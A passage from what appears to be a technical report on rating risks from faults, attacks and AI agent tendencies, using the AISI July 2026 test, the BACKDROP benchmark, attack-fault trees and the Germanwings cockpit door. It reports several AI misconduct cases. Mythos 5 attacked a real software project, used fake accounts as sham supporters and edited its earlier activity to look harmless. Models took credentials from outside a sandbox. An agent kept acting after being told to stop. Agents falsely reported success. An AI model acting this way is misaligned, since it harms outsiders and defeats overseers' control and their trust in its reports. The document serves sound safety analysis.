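An agent may also send email for reasons that people would judge differently. In another run of the fraud simulation, GPT-5.5 discovered the hidden payment, told the lawyer, and later warned investors not to rely on the notice, although the founder had told it to stop acting. The people responsible for a system define its losses, and here that person was the founder. To him the warning was a leak, but the investors would have called it a safeguard. Analysts studying a company's agent therefore have to decide whose losses count before they turn to the list of commands, particularly if the most senior controller might be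 committing the fraud.

The entries are also only predictions until someone tests them. Paduraru and colleagues propose recording every message and action of an agent, checking the record against rules that a program can evaluate, and locating the first step that breaks one. Testers would make small changes to the agent's inputs, such as planting text, and introduce faults in the services it uses. One rule might require verification before any action with outside effects. The hotel company could use such a setup to test planted instructions, missing replies and a deadline in the same run. Paduraru and colleagues have published the design but no results from a full trial.

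### The July 2026 test

Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during an AISI test also had several kinds of cause. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), the institute gave seven models a hacking challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations on the internet.

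AISI's staff had made two deliberate choices that allowed this. They gave the agents internet access to let them download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which would have hidden some of the models' ability. Both choices were common in such tests. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

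In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the exercise. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

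The model did the rest without being told to. It attacked the open-source project and created fake accounts to support its code. After someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, which is some evidence that the model's choices mattered. But the runs were not independent, because later agents found an earlier agent's public messages and reused its accounts. The October study by Järviniemi and colleagues avoids that problem. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had switched off the cyber safeguards for both models, so the settings alone do not explain the attacks.

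The model alone does not explain them either, because Mythos 5 could not have reached the project without internet access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic likewise attributed the episode to failures in both security controls and model behavior.

An analysis structured like the invoice example would list harm to people outside the test as the loss. The hazard is that an agent can act on those people or their systems, and the unsafe control action is that the agent submits malicious code to a real project. The table applies the rule about controllers to the safeguards.

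| Safeguard | Controller | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own restraint | Mythos 5 | The model attacked outsiders in some runs. |
| The developer's cyber safeguards | AISI's evaluators | They were off. |
| Limits on internet access | AISI's evaluators | Access was open. |
| Security monitoring | AISI's security team | It raised an alarm on July 28, up to three days after the behavior began. |
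| Review of the submitted code | A human maintainer of the project | The maintainer refused the code. |

The rule excludes the first three, because the model and the evaluators' settings were both part of the cause. The last two worked, and their controllers were not part of the cause. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alarm. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

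Mythos 5 also tried to weaken the last safeguard by making the fake accounts, all of which it controlled, look like independent supporters of the code. A maintainer who relied on the number of approvals would have included the attacker's own. The hotel's purchasing officer faces the same danger if the thief can answer the phone as the supplier, so the officer calls the number in the signed contract.

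The agent's own information was also unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the summaries of earlier work from the incident used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, which they had to correct before running their experiments. They also identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, though many human programmers use them. A monitor that relied on the summaries or the model's explanations would have had the same problem as an officer who reads the altered delivery record.

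Such a table is easy to fill in after an incident. AISI already knew that the agents had internet access, since it had chosen to give it to them. An analysis beforehand would have needed a scenario in which an agent uses that access against real people to finish its task, which AISI says it did not anticipate. The closest equivalent in the invoice example is the altered-record scenario, which analysts would leave out if they wrote only about faults, careless staff and outside attackers.

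Comparing the AISI incident with Anthropic's own shows where human intent still matters. AISI had opened internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, whereas Anthropic's models were online by mistake. Checking the settings against the plan would have caught Anthropic's mistake, but AISI's settings matched its plan, so someone had to question the plan itself.

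AISI has since begun adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block actions during a test and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Its staff must also justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Someone outside the evaluation team should judge that justification. Otherwise, the people who want the access would be approving their own request.

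## Can faults, attacks and agent tendencies be rated on one scale?

Faults, attacks and an agent's own tendencies can share a scale for severity. A payment sent to the wrong account, for example, costs the hotel company the same amount whatever caused it. But a shared scale for likelihood loses more information than it provides, because the likelihood of each cause depends on different things and changes for different reasons. The company still needs some idea of likelihood to decide which safeguards to pay for first.

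### What each number measures

The likelihood of a fault is a rate that the company can measure from its logs. For example, it might find that the payment program's reply goes missing once in 2,000 payments. Next month's rate will probably be similar if the equipment stays the same, though Qi and colleagues note that rare surprises still occur.

Analysts rate an attack by either the effort it needs or the probability that someone will try it. Carmakers rate effort by giving an attack points for the time, expertise and equipment it needs. Hiding text in an invoice takes almost no effort, yet a company might never receive such an invoice, or might receive one every day once thieves learn that it works. Past attacks don't reliably predict which will happen, because hackers keep changing their targets and strategies, as Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues note in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*.

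For an agent, the number is its propensity, or how often the model does a given thing when it has the opportunity. Testers put the model in a situation many times and count how often it does that thing. The result applies to that model with those instructions and tools. Unlike a worn part's failure rate, it can change when the instructions change. In Anthropic's reruns of its incidents, for example, one note from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from acting outside the exercise.

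A rating of "5%" could mean that one reply in 20 gets lost, that a thief has a one-in-20 chance of attempting a theft this year, or that a model altered a record in five trials out of 100. To compare these figures, an analyst has to know how many payments the company makes, how many thieves are interested and how often the agent has a reason to alter a record.

### Two safeguards, by accident and on purpose

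Suppose the company pays a faulty invoice only if two safeguards fail. One fails once in 1,000 times and the other once in 100. If the failures are independent, the company will pay, on average, one in every 100,000 faulty invoices (1/1,000 × 1/100).

The calculated rate assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If the same power cut disables both, they could fail together as often as once in 1,000 times, which is 100 times that rate.

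The calculation does not cover a thief who can trigger both failures. That thief has a close to 100% chance of getting past the safeguards, however rarely they fail by accident. It is more useful to ask how hard each safeguard is to disable and whether one action, such as stealing an administrator's password, disables both.

### Attack-fault trees

Engineers can show faults and attacks in one diagram, called an attack-fault tree. It joins a fault tree to an attack tree, which shows the different ways to achieve an attack. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives the example of a bank robbery. The robber needs the alarm to be off and the vault to be open. The alarm may be off because the robber hacked it or because of a power outage, which can be an accident or an attack. The vault may be open because the robber cracked it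 or an employee forgot to close it.

In *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees*, Kumar and Stoelinga (2017) used software to calculate results from these trees, including the most likely attack route, the costliest failure and the expected impact. An analyst can limit the search to what an attacker could do within a given time or budget, and find the attack step that most affects the result. Kumar and Stoelinga tried the method on three case studies. Researchers such as Pekaric, Raschke and colleagues (2026) still use attack-fault trees for joint safety and security analysis.

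Faults and attacks in the same diagram may need different probability calculations. Suppose either of two events would cause the harm, and their probabilities are 10% and 20%. If they are independent faults, both can happen, and the chance of at least one is 10% + 20% − 2%, or 28%. If they are two attacks and the attacker picks the one more likely to succeed, the chance is 20%. According to Stoelinga and colleagues, none of the six methods they reviewed for combining fault trees and attack trees accounts for this difference when calculating probabilities.

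The correction is right for an attacker who gets one attempt. An attacker who can make both attempts has the same 28% chance as the two faults, if the attempts are independent. The analyst therefore has to know something about the attacker's resources to combine the two probabilities.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives each fault a probability and each attack step a cost, rather than combining the two into one number. The result is a curve showing how much more an attacker must spend to raise the chance of success. In a small example, a system has two parts and shuts down if either one stops working. Each part has a 50% chance of having a fault, and it stops working only if it has the fault and the attacker also spends 10 units attacking it.

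| What the attacker knows | Plan | Maximum cost | Chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the faults | Attack one part | 10 | 50% |
| Nothing about the faults | Attack both parts | 20 | 75% |
| Which parts have faults | Attack a faulty part, if there is one | 10 | 75% |

An attacker who can see the faults gets the same chance of success for at most half the money. The average cost is even lower, at 7.5, because a quarter of the time neither part is faulty and the attacker spends nothing. The maximum cost matters to an attacker with a fixed budget and one target, while the average matters to one who attacks many similar systems.

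The last row often fits AI agents best. An agent that can read configuration files and error messages may find out which safeguards are broken before it does anything else. A thief outside the company would have to guess, unless the agent's replies revealed which ones were broken.

Steiner and Liggesmeyer also keep the scales separate. In their version, one tree contains both kinds of cause, but faults have probabilities and attacks have ratings such as low, medium and high. A rating is less precise than a cost, but it avoids false precision when nobody knows the cost. In either version, someone still has to supply the inputs, and Stoelinga and colleagues found no large case study of any joint method that could show how well this works in practice.

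### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The most direct way to get one number is to multiply probability by loss. Analysts working on terrorism for the US Department of Homeland Security defined risk as threat (the probability of an attack) times vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) times consequence (the loss if it does). If there is a 10% chance that a thief tries to steal something worth $200,000, and an attempt would have a 50% chance of succeeding, the expected loss is $10,000. A fault with a 5% chance of causing the same $200,000 loss also has an expected loss of $10,000. The company could then spend its money where it would reduce expected loss the most.

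Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, argued that this formula can misdirect spending. The three factors are ambiguous and subjective, and they are often correlated, which the formula does not allow for. Suppose an administrator leaves the supplier records unlocked on half of all days, and a thief who can tell when they are unlocked attacks on exactly those days. Threat and vulnerability are both 50%, so the formula gives a successful attack on 25% of days, but the real figure is 50%. A second target with 60% for each factor and no correlation between them would score 36%, so it would look worse than the first although it is safer.

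Cox's deeper objection is that an intelligent attacker chooses actions based on what the defender does. Cox proposed that the defender work out the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then choose the defense that leaves the defender best off after that response.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the formula as a "useful first-order indicator", mainly against similar criticism from a National Research Council committee. They accept that the probability of an attack is the hardest part to estimate. Experts find it easier to rank attacks than to give absolute probabilities, and any estimate should assume the current defenses. When a defense is added, analysts should estimate again. They may want to show officials both results, because the enemy may not have noticed the change.

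The best argument for using numbers is that leaving them out doesn't remove disagreement about how likely something is. In 1951 a US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of its authors had a 65% chance in mind, but the State Department took the phrase to mean something much less likely. The other authors' estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. A number would at least have exposed the disagreement.

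Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that re-estimating is not enough. If attackers learn the defender's ranking and avoid the attacks at the top, the ranking becomes wrong. If they use it to find the attack most likely to succeed, it becomes self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve this, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends spending everything on defending against B. The table shows the expected deaths calculated from their figures.

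| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend only B | Defend both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work, choosing A if both would | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending only B is best against an attacker who can't learn anything more. Otherwise it is a mistake, because an attacker who discovers that an attack on B would fail switches to A. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn choose the option with the least bad worst case, which here is defending both.

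Attackers of AI systems are often in the second or third row. A thief can buy access to the same model the hotel company uses and try different hidden instructions until one works, and the company would see only the version that worked.

Ezell objected in a letter that toy examples do not prove these alternatives would work at the scale of real terrorism analysis. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that analysts cannot allow for knowledge that only the attacker has. They are right on both points, but their examples don't show how often the formula gives bad advice in practice, and Ezell's doubt about scale is reasonable. The formula's rough product could still help the hotel company compare two attacks the same thief might try, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast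 or compares it directly with a failure rate.

### Estimating what an attacker will choose

Adversarial risk analysis tries to keep using probabilities while accounting for the attacker's choices. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain that the defender models the attacker's decision. The defender doesn't know the attacker's goals, resources or beliefs, so the defender assigns each a range of possible values. A computer draws a value for each, works out the best attack for an attacker with those values, and repeats this many times. The defender uses the share of simulated attackers who choose an attack as that attack's probability, then picks the defense with the best expected result.

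Suppose the hotel company simulates 1,000 thieves and finds that 600 would hide text in an invoice, 300 would phone an employee while posing as a supplier, and 100 would give up. If each of the two attacks has an expected loss of $10,000, the average loss is $9,000 per thief. Locking the records would stop the hidden-text attack, which would save $6,000 per thief if none of them changed their plans. When the company repeats the simulation with the records locked, 100 thieves still try hidden text and fail, 500 phone an employee, and 400 give up. The average loss is now $5,000, so the lock saves $4,000 per thief. These figures are invented, but they show how the method can account for thieves who change their plans.

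The method requires a probability for each opposing action, which Banks and colleagues say is the hardest quantity to obtain. They separate three kinds of uncertainty about it. First, the result of an attack depends partly on chance. Second, the defender does not know the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs. Third, the defender may not know whether the attacker makes decisions by careful calculation, by habit or at random.

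The most serious of these for an AI agent is probably uncertainty about how it makes decisions. A simulated thief wants money and looks for the easiest way to get it. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking in the replayed AISI run even though it could acknowledge the harm when asked, and analysts do not have a good model of that decision. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies adversarial risk analysis to insiders, which is the role Shah and colleagues would assign to an AI system. However, analysts are at least familiar with the motives of a human employee.

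Banks and colleagues think classical game theory leads to pessimistic and expensive defenses, because it assumes the opponent will do as much damage as possible. Brown and Cox accept some of that expense, since their defender plans for the worst case within a plausible range. A company that knows its likely attackers well can save money by using a simulation, but for a new kind of agent, planning for the worst case is safer because there is little information to put into one.

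### What 300 clean trials show

Testers can estimate an agent's propensity by observing its decisions instead of modeling them. Suppose they give an agent 300 opportunities to alter a delivery record and it never does. Its true propensity may be zero, but an agent with a 1% propensity would also have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of never altering the record. The 95% upper bound on the propensity is therefore about 1%.

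At that upper bound, a million comparable uses would include 10,000 altered records. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials with no altered records. That is feasible for a short question but impractical for a task that takes an agent several hours.

A measured rate also depends on the opportunities testers create. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

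The fall from 39% to about 3% is good evidence that the newer models behave better in this situation. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to rank the two newer models, since confirming it would take tens of thousands of scenarios. A company should not expect 3.1% of its tasks to end this way, because most real tasks do not run in a weakened sandbox. To estimate its own rate, it would have to multiply the figure by how often its agents encounter a similar weakness, which it may not know.

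Running more trials doesn't help if the model behaves differently in tests. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

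If the same share applied to the 300 clean trials, only 12 would be free of suspicion. With no bad acts in 12 trials, the upper bound on the rate of bad acts is about 22%. That bound is too high if suspicion doesn't change what the model does, but the testers would need separate evidence of that.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as a simulation, so believing that nothing is real can make a model more reckless. A measured propensity could therefore be too high or too low, and no statistical bound accounts for this error.

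### Several hazards in one task

Mixed pathways also raise the question of whether an analyst can rate each cause separately and then combine the ratings. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence. Its benchmark, BACKDROP, starts with 618 everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and other uses. Each task has up to six versions: one with no hazard, one with each of four hazards, and one with all the hazards that fit the task. The user's request and the correct result are the same in every version.

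In one task, the user asks an agent to change a password to one the user has chosen. In the version with an unauthorized request, a contact of the user emails to propose a different password. The contact isn't necessarily malicious but has no right to change the task. The table shows the average results for 16 models.

| Hazard in the task | Tasks completed | Earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|
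| None | 69.5% | |
| Someone other than the user asks to change the task | 37.7% | 42.2% |
| An action fails without showing whether it took effect | 56.6% | 21.8% |
| Someone asks for a change in an app outside the task | 53.6% | 19.3% |
| A record contains a planted instruction | 62.8% | 9.7% |
| All four | 31.3% | |

The last column shows the share of a model's successes in the hazard-free version that were lost, averaged over the models. The failed action ranks second in that column because it affected the weaker models most, and they had fewer successes to begin with.

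Planted instructions, which security researchers have studied most, did the least damage, but that result depends on the app they arrived through. They turned 3.6% of successes into failures when they arrived by email and 24.3% when they arrived by text message, so even a carefully measured propensity can vary nearly sevenfold between apps.

Together, the four hazards reduced task completion by less than their separate results would predict, probably because different hazards often spoil the same tasks. The four separate drops add up to 67.3 percentage points, which would leave almost no tasks completed. If each hazard had removed its share of successes independently of the others, models would have completed 21.4% of the tasks. With all four hazards present, they completed 31.3%, a drop of 38.2 points.

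For four of the strongest models, all four hazards together did less damage than the unauthorized request alone. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45.6% of tasks with that request and 56.0% with all four hazards, though it ran each version only once. Several odd messages at once may make a model more careful, but Lia and Dipta did not test this explanation. An ordinary attack-fault tree cannot represent this effect, because adding a fault or attack step never prevents the harm.

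Of the failures that Lia and Dipta detected in tasks that combined all the hazards, 18.9% had not appeared in any matching task with a single hazard. They call this figure an upper bound on the share of failures that truly came from hazards interacting. Still, a company that tests an agent for one hazard at a time could miss some failures and overestimate the total.

BACKDROP measures how often agents fail when a hazard is present. Lia and Dipta planted the hazards, so their results don't measure how often real users meet them. Suppose that, of a million tasks an agent would otherwise complete, 100,000 include an unauthorized request and 100 include a planted instruction. At BACKDROP's average failure rates, the agent would fail about 42,000 tasks because of the requests and about 10 because of the instructions. The company can count the unauthorized requests from confused colleagues and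 expect a similar number next year. But the 100 planted instructions could become 100,000 if thieves start making money from them.

Failures also differ in severity. When an action appeared to fail, agents often tried again without checking whether the first attempt had worked. In tests of that hazard alone, 41.3% of the runs where agents made this mistake ended with the action happening twice, while in 51.2% the app refused the repeat. With an $8,000 invoice, the first outcome would be an $8,000 overpayment and the second an error message.

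Companies have to use the payment records to estimate how often agents fail, because the agents' own reports are unreliable. With all the hazards present, agents falsely claimed success or reported doing something they had not done in 61.4% of runs, up from 27.4% without hazards.

### Estimating misuse and loss of control

Some researchers quantify the risk of deliberate AI misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a method that begins by choosing representative combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable nation-states, and the targets include banks, defense companies and power grids. Analysts estimate the risk without AI, break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalog of attackers' methods), and then estimate how much AI changes the risk.

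Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack with three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time, or 1.25 times a year. If AI raises the chance for one step to 80%, the attack succeeds 20% of the time, or twice a year. If easier attacks also attract 30 more groups, there are eight successes a year. The number of groups matters more than the technical improvement in this example, and it is harder to estimate.

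This calculation multiplies threat and vulnerability, so Cox's objection applies to it. But the analysts can draw on decades of records of cyberattacks, and because they are comparing the same attack with and without AI, some errors will affect both estimates and partly cancel out.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that nobody can yet do the same for loss of control. There is no agreed set of steps that leads to it, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of propensity are too immature to provide the numbers.

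The missing steps are the strongest of these reasons. The absence of catastrophes is weak evidence either way, since nobody knows how many comparable opportunities there have been. Analysts can count smaller incidents. For example, the ten out-of-bounds runs among the 122 in AISI's July 2026 test give a rough rate for agents leaving an exercise under those conditions. But analysts can't use that rate to estimate the chance that such an agent would go on to escape human control, because no one has established what would have to happen next.

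The claim that loss of control can't be quantified is convincing for catastrophes but less convincing for the smaller failures that might precede them. A developer can measure how often its agents exceed their permissions and how long staff take to stop them, and track whether these figures improve, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

### Choosing a rating

A single number is the easiest to use in a budget, and it works well for faults with good records. The hotel company can reasonably compare the yearly cost of lost replies with that of forgotten cancellations. For attacks and agent tendencies, a single number looks as reliable but may be based on a guess about who will attack or on a test that the agent recognized as a test. If an insurer or a board insists on a number, the company should give a range and recalculate it after every change to the defenses or the model.

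Analysts can leave out likelihood, as in STPA, and require a constraint for every route to an unacceptable loss. This suits losses so severe that they would be unacceptable at any plausible probability. It is less useful when a company can afford to block only three of six routes to the same loss, because it doesn't show which routes are most likely.

For most AI systems, it is best to rate severity on one scale and keep the likelihoods of faults, attacks and agent tendencies separate. The hotel company would record a different kind of evidence for each cause and revise it for different reasons.

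| Cause | Evidence of likelihood | When to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment program's reply goes missing. | Failures per 1,000 payments, from the logs | The program or network changes. |
| A thief plants an instruction. | Effort needed, and which attacks already work on the model | Someone publishes a new attack, or the company changes its defenses. |
| The agent alters a delivery record. | Share of trials, with an upper bound and the share in which the agent suspected a test | The model, its instructions or its tools change. |

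This requires more judgment than a formula does, since someone has to weigh a frequent small loss against an attack that takes few resources. But the person deciding can see what kind of evidence supports each rating.

In a mixed pathway, the analyst should also assume that an attacker will take every step they can, and should count an accident as unlikely only if the attacker can't cause it, detect it or wait for it. For the agent's steps, the analyst should use the upper bound on the rate, not the observed rate.

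In the scenario where a thief's invoice gets through only if the agent alters a delivery record, the agent's propensity to do so could still be 1% even if it altered none in 300 trials. A single invoice would then have at most a 1% chance of succeeding, but a thief who sends 300 would have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The company should therefore lock the delivery records before it runs another 300 trials.

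## When do safety measures and security measures work against each other?

Locking the delivery records would stop the thief and the agent from changing them, but it would also make honest mistakes slower to fix. If a clerk enters 40 mattresses when 50 arrived, the agent can't correct the entry, and the hotel company may pay its supplier late.

Safety and security measures can conflict when a system has to allow an action in one situation and prevent it in another, but receives the same signals in both. Engineers can resolve some of these conflicts by adding a signal that distinguishes the two situations. Otherwise, someone has to decide which loss matters more.

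### Four relations

In 2010 Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou described four ways safety and security can interact: conditional dependency, mutual reinforcement, antagonism and independence. Kriaa (2016), in a doctoral thesis on industrial control systems, gives examples of each.

Conditional dependency means that one kind of protection works only if the other does. Railway signals keep trains apart only if nobody has tampered with them. Security can also depend on safety. After an accident, safety functions may take over the operators' screens and displace security alarms, making an intruder harder to notice.

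In mutual reinforcement, one measure serves both safety and security. Engineers often attach a check number to a message so that the receiver can detect transmission errors. An attacker who alters the message can calculate a new check number to match. A message authentication code requires a secret key, so it detects both errors and tampering, and the engineers no longer need the simpler check.

Safety and security are antagonistic when a measure for one undermines the other. For example, one European carmaker's luxury model unlocked its doors after rolling over, so that people could get out. The car detected a rollover by the weight on its roof. Thieves learned to unlock it by jumping on the roof, and the carmaker found that they were stealing the model unusually often.

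Two measures are independent if neither affects the other's purpose. For example, a second, identical controller improves safety because it can take over when the first breaks down, but it doesn't improve security because an attacker who knows a flaw in one can use it on both. A team that recognizes this won't assume that a safety measure also protects against attackers.

*From antagonisms to synergies*, a systematic review, found that researchers concentrate on harmful interactions between safety and security and seldom analyze the helpful ones. Conflicts may therefore be a smaller share of real interactions than the literature suggests.

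### Three ways to settle a conflict over a door

The standard example of antagonism is an exit door, which should open for people escaping a fire and stay shut to burglars. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, tried to represent it in 14 modeling methods. In a network of probabilities, the conflict consists of two inequalities:

- P(someone is trapped | locked) > P(someone is trapped | unlocked)
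- P(a burglar gets in | unlocked) > P(a burglar gets in | locked)

The inequalities show a conflict, but an engineer still has to decide what to do with the door, and one way is to rank the losses. Suppose a locked door would lead to one death in 2,000 years and an unlocked one to a $20,000 burglary every four years. Locking the door saves $5,000 a year in burglaries but causes an average of 0.0005 deaths a year, so it is worthwhile only if a death counts for less than $10 million. If burglaries were twice as common, the threshold would be $20 million. They might well become more common, since burglars can learn that the door is unlocked.

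Most people would avoid this calculation by putting lives before property and leaving the door unlocked. That rule is sound for a shop, though it means accepting some burglaries. It doesn't help when lives are at stake on both sides.

A second way is to redesign the door with a push bar, which lets anyone inside open it while it stays locked from the outside. This nearly removes the conflict, because people escaping are inside and burglars are usually outside. However, the hardware costs money, and someone already inside can still let a burglar in.

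The third way is a mode-dependent rule, which changes what the system does in an emergency. For example, an electric lock might hold the door shut until the fire alarm sounds and then release it. Such a rule is only as secure as the signal that changes the mode. Kolb and colleagues point out that an intruder can set off the alarm to release the lock. The carmaker's rollover sensor had the same weakness.

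In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis propose a general approach that can include any of these. Engineers favor either safety or security where the two conflict, then add a layer of protection for the other. For example, the shop could leave its door unlocked and hire a guard. This is sensible, but the extra layer costs money and can also fail. Menon and Vidalis had not yet tested the idea in a case study.

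Models can help engineers compare the options. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* uses a model to choose between conflicting requirements. The model represents faults and attacks in a single diagram whose parts can change state over time. But none of the methods that Kolb and colleagues reviewed introduced a new measure for trade-offs between safety and security. An engineer can calculate how much each option would reduce safety or security, but still has to decide how much weight to give each loss.

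### The Germanwings cockpit door

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, regulators required reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. They also considered what would happen if the pilots passed out behind such a door. The final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, describes how the lock on one Airbus A320 dealt with both problems.

A crew member outside the cockpit could enter an emergency code on a keypad to get in. A buzzer then sounded in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody inside responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. A pilot who suspected a hijacker could move a switch to LOCK, which canceled the request and disabled the keypad for five minutes. Selecting LOCK again restarted the five minutes. If the lock lost power, the door unlocked.

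On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings aircraft was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The captain left the cockpit, and the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain left, someone outside asked to be let in. The co-pilot kept the door locked and didn't answer the intercom. The cockpit recorder picked up sounds like violent blows on the door, which could withstand small-arms fire. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

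The table shows how the lock handles three situations.

| Outside | Inside | What the door should do | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain, with the emergency code | A co-pilot who has passed out | Open | Opens after 15 seconds |
| A hijacker who has forced the crew to reveal the code | A pilot who selects LOCK | Stay shut | Stays shut |
| The captain, with the emergency code | A co-pilot who selects LOCK and intends to crash | Open | Stays shut |

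When a pilot defends the cockpit against a hijacker, the person outside enters the code and the person inside selects LOCK. The lock receives the same inputs when a suicidal co-pilot keeps the captain out, so no rule based only on those inputs can give the right result in both cases.

Regulators assumed the threat would come from outside the cockpit, and the BEA says they never fully considered a threat from inside. Analysts using STPA could have identified the unsafe control action, a pilot selecting LOCK when the other pilot needs to get in, without imagining a suicide. That is easy to say in hindsight, and identifying the problem would not have solved it.

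The BEA considered three redesigns. Pilots could open the door from outside with a fingerprint, or a pilot leaving the cockpit could take a key. Both add a signal that distinguishes a pilot from a passenger, but a hijacker could steal the key or force a pilot to use the fingerprint reader. Airlines could also move the door back so that the pilots' side included a lavatory, which would leave passengers with one fewer. The BEA concluded that these designs would either weaken security or add cost with little security benefit, and wrote that a door "cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." It ranked a hijacking as the greater danger and recommended no change to the door.

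The remaining option was to change who is in the cockpit. Three days after the crash, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the European aviation regulator EASA recommended that two authorized people be there at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant could take their place and open the door if necessary. But the BEA warned that an additional person in the cockpit could be a security risk, and noted that pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft even with another pilot beside them.

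In July 2016 EASA let each airline decide, based on its own risk assessment, whether to require two people in the cockpit. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (May 2026) again recommends two, citing experience in the United States, China and Japan and at European airlines that had kept the rule. EASA says such policies haven't introduced risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out. It also cites research showing that reinforced doors can create safety risks when a pilot is incapacitated.

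The new recommendation is meant to limit the rule's drawbacks for security and for passengers. The second person must know when to open the door and must not distract the pilot. Airlines must keep the door open as briefly as possible, and they should leave the senior flight attendant in the cabin to handle emergencies there. An airline may still choose not to follow the rule if it shows that its alternative is equally safe.

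EASA's case is reasonable, but it rests mainly on operating experience. Deliberate crashes are so rare that the absence of one is weak evidence of whether the rule works. The stronger argument is that the rule also helps when a lone pilot faints, because that benefit doesn't depend on predicting anyone's intentions.

### Emergency access and quick patches

Kolb and colleagues note that passwords protect patients' records but get in the way during an emergency. The insulin pump has the same problem. If its wearer is unconscious with low blood glucose, a paramedic may have to stop the pump without knowing the password. But if anyone could stop it by radio without a password, a stranger across the street could do it too.

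A stop button on the pump would let the paramedic act and require an attacker to be within reach. The button should only stop the pump, because an extra dose can kill faster than a short interruption. Designers can make a command easier to give in an emergency if misusing it does little immediate harm. Some hospitals apply a similar idea to records. Staff can bypass the normal access rules, and the hospital reviews each case later. This keeps treatment fast, but the review detects snooping only after someone has read the record.

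Remote access creates a longer-lasting conflict. Kriaa cites a report on offshore oil and gas platforms, where outside suppliers need remote access to maintain the safety instrumented systems. The attackers at the Saudi petrochemical plant reached the same kind of system. Opening the connection only during scheduled maintenance would reduce the risk of attack, but a supplier might then be unable to help in an emergency.

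Safety and security teams need different timing for security patches. A security team wants to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw. According to Menon and Vidalis, safety engineers must first retest the patched system as thoroughly as its importance to safety requires. Kriaa adds that patching often means restarting a control system that runs a continuous process, so operators have to schedule it in advance.

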